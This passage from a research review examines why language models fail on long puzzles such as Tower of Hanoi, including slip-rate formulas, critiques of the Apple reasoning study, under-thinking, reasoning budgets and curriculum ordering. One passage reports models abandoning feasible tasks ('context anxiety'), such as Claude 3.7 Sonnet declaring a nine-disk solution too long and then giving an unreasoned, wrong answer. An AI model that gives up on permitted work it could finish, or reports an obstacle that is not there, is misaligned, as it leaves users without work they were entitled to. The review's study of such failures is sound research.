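Slips can also make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse. This is what happens to a model that gets 99% of its moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle:

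| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that an abrupt drop in accuracy is a sign that models match patterns, because a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But the p^t formula, which they also give, produces an abrupt drop with no change in how the model works.

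DeepSeek-R1's results fit this formula quite well. It solved eight-disk Hanoi 18.2% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and have a better than 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed at nine disks.

They doubt that chance errors are the cause, because R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they turned off random sampling so that it always wrote its most likely next token. That test is weaker evidence than it looks, because without sampling a model gives essentially one answer per puzzle, and if only 18% of its sampled answers are right, that one answer could easily be wrong. A model can also lose track of the disks without any randomness.

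The slip rate isn't really constant, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total, which requires no planning. Models that answered without reasoning, including larger ones, became more likely to make a mistake once the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Reasoning models did not show this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

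Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested slips on Hanoi itself. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the binary rule, numbered ten disks in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, although the models had nothing to work out. The p^t formula fits such data poorly, so Raju and Netrapalli assume that small errors in attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which a prediction can plausibly go wrong. When there are two directions, it simplifies to

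accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With r at 0.0001, the threshold formula gives an accuracy of 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant slip rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accuracy under the threshold formula therefore stays high for longer and then falls faster.

These results also help explain why Shojaee and colleagues saw no improvement when they put a solution algorithm in the prompt. For Hanoi, the models presumably already knew the algorithm, as Chan points out, and had trouble carrying it out. For checker jumping, the supplied algorithm was to try each legal move and go back when stuck, so the models still had to search.

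### The objections and what became of them

The best-known reply to the Apple study is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors. Its three main objections are still worth checking, because other critics also raised them and one objection led to a correction.

The 64,000-token limit can't explain why the collapse began at seven or eight disks. At about ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the first wrong move in those attempts typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the objection that the models ran out of tokens on the largest puzzles, and dropped everything above 12 disks.

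A better version of the objection is that models stop before they reach the limit. When Chan repeated the Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without any reasoning. This could also explain why, in the Apple study, Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. Reasoning may therefore get shorter for reasons other than the difficulty of the individual moves.

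How much this matters depends on the model. *Lost in Context* (2026) tested puzzles of up to 12 disks and attributed failures to either a lack of ability or "context anxiety", which roughly means giving up on a task that would have fit in the available context. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two causes are hard to separate, since a model may give up because it can't do the task. Still, the objection seems strongest for the two reasoning models that the Apple team examined most closely.

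In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up, and they conclude that the puzzle's structure is partly the cause. But the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle, so accumulated errors would explain the result equally well.

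The objection about river crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted the models' attempts at these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles. Their comparison with Hanoi still holds because it uses three pairs and a boat that holds two, which is solvable.

Lawsen's last objection is to the form of the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The full list would have 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but Chan also reports that leading models can write this program.

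Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. This is a fair defense of their experiment, but it narrows the conclusion. The models couldn't write out hundreds of moves reliably, but they may still have known how to solve the puzzle. Chan doubts that a person could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either.

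### When the number of steps predicts failure

Step count is a good predictor of difficulty for models as long as the puzzle, its rules and the form of the answer stay the same. This was still true of newer models when Utsho and colleagues tested nine puzzles on systems including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, though stronger models handled larger puzzles before the drop. That size differed between puzzles, so a threshold from one can't be applied to another.

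A small change in the rules can break the relationship. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so every actor always stays with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but no search. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences work.

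Checking each step can make a very long puzzle solvable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a separate model call for each move and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

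1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of four votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, and the whole puzzle succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero. Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer at every step. This is easy to arrange in the Tower of Hanoi but wouldn't be in a puzzle that requires search.

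Tools have a similar effect on current models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different reasoning task with an adjustable number of steps. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at 127 steps. At 255 steps, one model solved a single problem and the other solved none. With tools, they solved 44 of 50 deep problems, even counting failed requests as wrong answers. The number of steps therefore predicts little about a model that can write and run a program, because a program for a thousand steps is usually no longer than one for ten.

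## Reasoning length and the claim that models under-think

On the hardest puzzles in the Apple study, models failed and also wrote less reasoning than on slightly smaller puzzles. One common reading is that they under-thought, meaning that they spent less reasoning on a problem than it required. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), presents this as a general weakness: models reason at great length about simple problems and too little about complex ones. The argument usually goes like this:

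1. This problem is hard.
2. Hard problems need more reasoning than easy ones.
3. The model reasoned only briefly.
4. Therefore, the model under-thought.

The first two statements usually rest on a human difficulty label. For example, *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on programming contest problems, sorted into easy, medium and hard by the contest sites' ratings. Most models' answers were about 30% longer on medium problems than on easy ones, but only 15% longer on hard problems than on medium ones. Yang and colleagues took this modest increase as a sign of possible "under-reasoning".

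The sites rate problems for human programmers, so "hard" means hard for people. The comparison doesn't show that longer answers would have solved more of the hard problems. The best model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was right in 41% of attempts at easy problems, 3% at medium ones and none at hard ones. If it had not learned the algorithm a hard problem requires, it would probably have failed at twice the length too. The 15% growth in length is too little only if the hard problems needed more than 15% extra reasoning, which nobody had measured.

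Measuring difficulty by the model's own results fixes only the first statement. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reasoning models on MATH, counting a question as hard for a model if all ten of its attempts failed. Both models wrote less on questions that were hard for both than on questions that were hard for only one (5,846 tokens against 6,646 for the first model, and 6,500 against 7,387 for the second). Su and colleagues concluded that models sometimes under-think problems beyond their abilities.

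But every answer was also cut off at about 8,000 tokens. The average lengths are so close to this limit that many answers probably reached it, so the figures don't show how much the models would have written without it. Some questions that neither model solved may also have a wrong answer key, and more reasoning would not help with those.

### What under-thinking can mean

People use "under-thinking" to mean three things. A model may write fewer tokens than one would expect from the difficulty label, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. It may abandon a promising approach before finishing it, however many tokens it writes. Or it may stop when further reasoning would have made a correct answer more likely.

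Only stopping too soon implies that a larger reasoning budget would help. The other two can even have opposite effects on answer length, because a model that keeps abandoning good approaches may write very long answers.

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and science questions. Wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as correct ones, and the models changed approach far more often in them, typically with a word like "alternatively".

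Frequent changes could simply mean that a model has no idea how to solve the problem. To separate this from giving up on a good idea, Wang and colleagues had one language model split each wrong answer into separate "thoughts", and two others judge whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. Their under-thinking score is the average, over all wrong answers, of

1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / total tokens)

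An answer with no correct thought scores 0. In one example, QwQ produced 25 thoughts over 7,681 tokens, but the first thought, which ended at token 411, would have led to a correct answer. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946.

More capable models didn't consistently have lower under-thinking scores. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ (73% against 47%) and had a lower under-thinking score (0.37 against 0.65). On the hardest MATH problems, it was also more accurate (93% against 84%) but had a higher score (0.65 against 0.58). DeepSeek-R1's under-thinking score on the AIME is based on only eight wrong answers.

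Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This figure may be too high, because the judges marked 18% of wrong thoughts as correct in a check. If those errors were independent, an answer with six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of having at least one marked as correct (1 − 0.82⁶). Errors on the same problem are probably related, which would lower that chance, but many answers had more than six thoughts, which would raise it.

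One of the judges was also much better at math than QwQ, scoring 61% on the 2024 AIME compared with QwQ's 38% over repeated attempts. QwQ may have been unable to finish an approach that the judge could.

The best evidence that models under-think comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made words that signal a change of approach, like "alternatively", less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought, dividing their odds by about 20. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so giving up on an approach too early seems to cause some of its failures. But the number of these words in its answers fell only from 16.1 to 13.9. In DeepSeek-R1's answers it fell from 13.8 to 5.7, and accuracy rose by just one point, so frequent switching is probably often a symptom of being stuck.

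### What reasoning length follows

Reasoning length doesn't reliably show how much reasoning a problem requires, so a short answer to a hard problem isn't necessarily a sign of under-thinking. On problems from the AMC and related contests, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found harder, even when the model could reliably solve them. This pattern became stronger at higher reasoning settings. A long answer therefore doesn't show that the model needed all those tokens, and a shorter one might have been enough.

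Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure. Their results are better evidence for the link to human difficulty than against a link to failure, since length also rose as the model's success rate fell. Separating the two would require comparing problems that the model solves equally often but that differ in difficulty for students.

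The length of a model's reasoning also tracks how long people take to solve a problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. They timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

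Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that human time and DeepSeek-R1's token count correlated at 0.97 across the averages for the seven problem types. With seven data points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Within a single type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so human time accounted for about a third of the variation in token count.

Some of the link between human response time and reasoning length could come from reading, because longer questions take people longer and may also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the link between human time and reasoning length remained clear after the researchers controlled for question length.

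Hu and Wang found more detailed agreement in arithmetic. They compared simpler problems with ones that had an extra number, an extra digit, a carry, or subtraction instead of addition. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This suggests the models were not just padding every answer with a standard amount of text.

However, none of these correlations shows whether a model reasons for long enough, because they would be the same if it wrote half as many tokens on every problem.

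The link between length and difficulty also depends on training. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested it on maze problems, where one can count exactly how much work a given method takes. Each problem was a 30 × 30 grid with a start, a goal and usually some walls. They solved the mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

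steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is seven steps from the goal, a neighboring cell closer to the goal has a value of 1 + 6 = 7, and one farther away has 1 + 8 = 9. A* explores the closer cell first and turns to the other only if walls block the more promising routes. Palod and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations A* performs.

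Researchers generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm and wrote out as text every operation the A* search algorithm performed to solve them. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, to produce this record followed by the path. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its reasoning was roughly as long as the A* record.

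On mazes from a different generator, the match disappeared. The model did even worse on 100 grids without walls, finding a valid path in only five and, on some of the easiest, writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A person would find an empty grid trivial, but the model had never trained on anything like it, because its training mazes, made with Wilson's algorithm, have exactly one route between any two cells. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires.

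This is convincing for their model but less so for large reasoning models. The maze model learned by copying records of a search, whereas models like DeepSeek-R1 also get rewards for correct answers. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study in which models trained with rewards had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for models that had learned to imitate the reasoning of reward-trained models. Still, the maze results give another reason not to infer effort directly from length, since an unusual problem can produce a long answer without being hard.

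### The shortest reasoning that is enough

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a question's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest opening part of its reasoning that yields the correct answer, rather than the length of all its reasoning. They split the reasoning at line breaks, stopped it after each step, and added a sentence to make the model answer immediately. A question that the model first answered correctly after step 12 had a difficulty of 12 steps, and one it could answer without any reasoning had a difficulty of zero.

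A model that continues past this point may end with the correct answer anyway, in which case the extra reasoning is merely wasteful. If it ends with a wrong answer, Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking. They tested five models on questions about images, and two more on GPQA (graduate-level science) and the 2025 AIME. These are the results for the text questions:

| Model and test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | Normal length in steps | Length if stopped there |
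|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| Intern-S1, AIME | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

Achieving these enormous gains in practice would require already having the correct answers. Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't require them, stopping once the model's answer had stayed the same for five steps. On the image questions, this lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

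The main weakness of the measure is that it counts a lucky early guess as sufficient reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that made five independent random guesses while reasoning would have a 76% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). The measure would then record a small amount of reasoning as enough, and if the final guess was wrong, it would attribute the error to the extra reasoning.

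Caldarella and colleagues reply that a lucky guess is much less likely without answer options, yet harmful overthinking was more common on image questions without them (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is a good argument that luck doesn't explain all the harmful overthinking, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how long the models reasoned. The AIME results also suggest this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and so are hard to guess. But a model that tries out several candidates could still mention the right number without having found a reason to prefer it.

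A stricter measure would require the same opening part to produce the right answer in most of several attempts, with any answer options reordered each time. It would still miss the most important kind of under-thinking, because it uses only the reasoning the model wrote. If no part of that reasoning produces the correct answer, the measure can't show whether another thousand tokens would have done so.

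### Varying the reasoning budget

To show that a model stops reasoning too soon, a researcher needs to keep the model and the problem the same, change only the amount of reasoning, and check whether accuracy rises above its usual level.

Suppose two contest problems have the same human rating, and a model normally writes about 1,000 tokens on each. A researcher runs it 100 times per problem at each of three budgets:

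| Reasoning budget | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 20% correct | 2% correct |
| 4,000 tokens | 55% correct | 3% correct |
| 16,000 tokens | 85% correct | 2% correct |

The model under-thinks only problem A, where the rise from 20% to 55% is more than five standard errors. On problem B, it lacks something that more tokens don't supply, perhaps a theorem or a way of picturing the problem. The argument from human labels does not distinguish between the two problems.

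Multiplication shows a similar contrast. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however long it reasoned. For numbers in between, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as reasoning got longer. But the model itself determined how long it reasoned, and a calculation may run long because it has already gone wrong, so the fall doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors. To test that, the researcher has to set the reasoning budget.

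Asking a model to use a certain number of tokens is a poor way to control how long it reasons. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat, but because the length changed so little, this is weak evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help. Effort settings can have the same problem. When Hu and Wang raised the setting from low to high, the length of the models' reasoning on arithmetic hardly changed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tests whether more reasoning reduces cognitive biases, therefore measures the tokens that models actually use.

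A more reliable method is to stop the model at a fixed point and make it answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. Accuracy rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length.

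This model under-thinks when limited to 512 tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that it under-thinks when it has no limit. Cutting reasoning short can show only whether the later part was useful. The model got 76.8% without a limit, and nobody tested it by making it continue past its usual stopping point.

Carlon and colleagues also show why a short answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model under-thought. They let GPT-OSS models finish at low or medium effort, then stopped the same models at high effort after the same number of tokens. The finished answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the interrupted ones, mostly because the high-effort runs hadn't reached an answer yet. When allowed to finish, high-effort runs could reach a higher accuracy.

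Researchers can test whether a model under-thinks at its normal length by adding the word "Wait" whenever it is about to stop reasoning. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When More Thinking Hurts*, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell slightly to 54.9%. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for Level 1 problems and 7,500 for Level 5. This supports the premise that problems humans label as harder need more reasoning, at least on average.

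Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent, however. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues count 43 answers that change from wrong to right and 61 that change from right to wrong, which should leave 18 fewer solved problems. Yet the accuracy they report rises slightly over the same range, from 53.8% to 54.9%. The drop in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is also equivalent to only about half a problem. The large gains at small token budgets agree with other work, but the claim that extra reasoning does harm needs better evidence.

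Researchers can also choose test problems by how much reasoning helps models instead of by human difficulty ratings. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 types of reasoning task and kept only the 11 on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 percentage points, then added two mathematics contests. On the resulting test, Qwen3-235B got 18.9% right with reasoning turned off and 55.5% with it on. On a separate set of simple questions, such as converting one meter to centimeters, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3% and used about 1,600 tokens per question.

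Qwen3-235B therefore under-thinks the harder tasks when its reasoning is turned off. The benchmark is less informative about models that already reason, because it measures under-thinking by their accuracy on these tasks. A reasoning model that solves 55% of them may have stopped too soon on the rest, or it may be unable to solve them however long it reasons.

More recent results also show that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the task. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative game in which players have different information about a bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and 59.7% with no limit. But on the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues used, Gemini 4 Neon did no better with twelve times as much reasoning.

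Even when more computation helps, a longer chain of reasoning may not be the best use of it. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that models could give more accurate answers by using the same computation in other ways, such as trying a problem several times and choosing the most common answer. A researcher who tests only longer reasoning could therefore miss problems that a model would solve in a new attempt.

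## Choosing and ordering training data by difficulty

Developers use difficulty labels to decide which problems to train a model on and in what order. Hard problems are expensive to write and check, so training would be much cheaper if a model could learn to solve them by training on easy ones. A curriculum orders training examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard.

### Learning hard problems from easy ones

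Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard examples one can get from easy ones. They mainly used Llama 2 70B on ARC, GSM8K, science and mathematics questions from MMLU, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that each combine several facts. Human labels separated easy from hard, such as grades 3 to 5 against grade 8 in ARC, or two to three steps against six or more in GSM8K. On the hard questions, they calculated

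share recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the gain that the hard ones do.

Easy examples recovered between 72% and 100%, depending on the test and the label. The ARC result for grade level is fairly precise (96%, give or take 10 points), but the margin was 59 points for MMLU, 60 for GSM8K and 93 for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result is therefore compatible with easy examples being useless.

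These results involve very little data. In the main experiments, Llama 2 saw only eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, and its weights didn't change. Eight examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K as a whole from 5% to 56%. Eight problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so the examples must mostly have helped the model use skills it already had. Hase and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They also tried trivially simple examples in the right format, and accuracy on hard questions still varied with the examples, so the examples did more than show the format.

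The benefit shrank as the examples got easier. On college questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gain, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. But the eighth- and third-grade examples came from ARC, so the change of test could explain part of the drop.

Kordi and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion by training models on problems of similar difficulty. They sorted the problems in each of their six tests by IRT difficulty and split them into ten equal bins, with bin sizes ranging from about 76 problems for MuSR to 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. They trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each model on the other nine bins.

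Models improved mostly on bins close to the one they were trained on. Qwen2.5 14B improved on easy MMLU-Pro questions after training on the easiest bin, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the scale upward. After training on the hardest bins of BBH, it did worse on easy questions than it had with no training. Training on any ARC bin produced almost no gain, while training on GSM8K produced moderate gains for the Qwen models but few for the Llama models.

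### Do blurred labels explain the disagreement?

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones, partly because human labels don't separate the two properly. If many questions labeled easy are hard for models, training on them is partly training on hard questions.

Suppose a human difficulty label has a correlation of 0.2 with model difficulty and both follow a bell curve. The easiest and hardest thirds by the human label would then differ in model difficulty by only 0.44 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.5 for the easiest and hardest tenths by model difficulty itself.

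But Hase and colleagues also split the questions without using human judgments, by the probability that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to the correct answers. Training on easy examples still recovered most of the gain. Imprecise labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the two studies differ in several other ways that could matter as much.

One difference is that Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before that training. On ARC, even training on a neighboring difficulty bin hardly helped, so there was almost no gain for easy examples to recover. The models also differed in their prior training. Llama 2 70B was a base model that had never been trained to follow instructions, so it had a lot to gain from a few examples, while the seven newer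 models had already had that training.

Training all of a model's weights for five passes through a bin can also damage the model in ways that putting ten examples in a prompt can't. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse. They replaced these with correct solutions sampled from Qwen and Llama models, but presumably kept the original solutions for problems that those models never solved. Most of those problems would be in the hardest bins, so a model trained on a hard bin may have had worse solutions to learn from as well as harder problems.

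Individual results in the study are also noisy. A GSM8K bin has about 132 problems, and if training changes the outcome on a tenth of them, the standard error of the gain is nearly three percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across models and tests.

The two findings are compatible. A few easy examples can be enough to draw out an ability the model already has, and extensive training on one narrow range of difficulty can still fail to improve performance at other levels. Easy examples may even work better than hard ones for drawing out an existing ability. Hase and colleagues found that when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard MMLU questions than training on hard data.

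### Easy first or hard first

Teachers usually start with easy problems, and several researchers have proposed training models the same way. Jung and Jung (*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, 2025) propose ordering problems by the number of steps in a strong model's written reasoning, from few to many, but report no experiments. They argue that measuring difficulty by a model's loss is circular, because the loss reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the weaknesses of one version of the model.

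Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, ran a test very close to this one. They trained three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders, by imitation of written solutions. A language model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, had counted the steps in each problem, so these are not human labels in the strict sense. Accuracy afterward was as follows:

| Model and test | Random order | Few steps first | Many steps first |
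|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

All three models did better on GSM8K when they started with the long problems, the opposite of what Jung and Jung predicted. On MATH, the best order depended on the model.

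Each test had 512 problems, which gives a standard error of about two points per score and up to three for the difference between two scores. The 2.1-point loss for Llama when problems with few steps came first could therefore easily be chance. The 8.4-point gain when problems with many steps came first is weaker evidence than it would be alone, because it is the largest of 120 comparisons with random order in the same table, covering four difficulty measures. Even if order made no difference, the largest of 120 would often be nearly this big. These standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

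If the effect is real, it may depend more on how training ends than on how it begins. A model that starts with long problems finishes on short ones, which resemble GSM8K. A model that finishes on long problems may be better prepared for MATH, and two of the three models did do better on MATH when trained in that order. Jia and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which hard-first training tends to suit easier tests and easy-first training tends to suit harder ones.

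Difficulty measures taken from the model itself were also inconclusive. Ordering by perplexity, with the least surprising text first, beat the reverse order in 11 of 15 comparisons. Coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

Badly measured labels could explain weak results like these, but they can't explain the null result for deductive reasoning that Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of inference steps, and puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, with a known number of characters. These counts predicted well how hard the problems were for models. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 95% of the one-step arithmetic problems, 39% of the five-step ones and 3% of those with eleven or more.

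Mordig and colleagues trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on shorter problems and tested them on both shorter and longer ones. With the same number of training updates, no easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy or mixed schedule was consistently better than random sampling. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 1B solved 27% of the longest arithmetic problems with random sampling and 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum. Training improved accuracy a great deal, almost regardless of the order of the problems. A curriculum might still have reached the same accuracy sooner, since final scores don't measure how quickly a model learns.

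### Why the best order changes between tasks

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, also found that no fixed schedule was always best:

| Task and difficulty label | Easy to hard | Half easy to hard, half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, by blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (generated arithmetic), by steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
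| KodCode (programming), by a GPT model's pass rate | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

The only task where random order won was the one with difficulty labels from a model, so a model's label isn't necessarily useful for ordering. The label was a GPT model's pass rate, while the model being trained was Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Their explanation is that tasks differ in how much training on one level of difficulty helps the others. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to lower the loss. If g₁ is the gradient for easy problems and g₂ the gradient for hard ones, the relative benefit to easy problems of a training step on hard ones is approximately

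(g₁ · g₂) / (g₁ · g₁)

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. With g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (1, 3), this is 2/4, or 0.5, so a step on hard problems improves the easy ones half as much as a step on easy problems would. If the value is negative, the step makes the easy problems worse.

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving performance on easier ones, so training could safely end on hard puzzles. The benefit was much weaker in the other two tasks, where a model that finishes on hard problems can lose some of its earlier gains. Ding and Ye used these estimates to adjust the mix during training and reached 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, and the adjustment rule requires choosing several settings.

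### Difficulty from a series of models

A static ordering can work better when it comes from models of increasing strength. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ordered a series of models from weakest to strongest and kept only the problems that every model below some level failed and every model from that level up solved. They call these transitional problems and use that level as the measure of difficulty. With five models, a problem that the first two fail and the other three solve is assigned to the third model's level. They exclude a problem if, for example, the second model solves it but the third fails.

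Each series consisted of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, saved versions of one model during training, or one model with different numbers of examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, training from the lowest difficulty level to the highest beat random order, the reverse order, and curricula based on step count and problem length.

Part of this advantage comes from choosing good problems rather than ordering them. For instance, a problem with the wrong answer in its key would usually drop out because the strongest models would fail it. But order seems to matter too, since the same transitional problems worked best in ascending order, less well in random order, and worst in descending order. The margin was smaller for the series based on prompt examples.

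In chess, Inamdar and colleagues also tested which difficulty level of puzzles improves a model most. They trained Maia-2, a program that imitates people at a chosen playing strength, on puzzles from one level at a time. Training on the level just above its current strength almost always gave the largest improvement on puzzles at that level. Because Maia-2 imitates human players, this is some evidence that the right kind of human data can help order problems.

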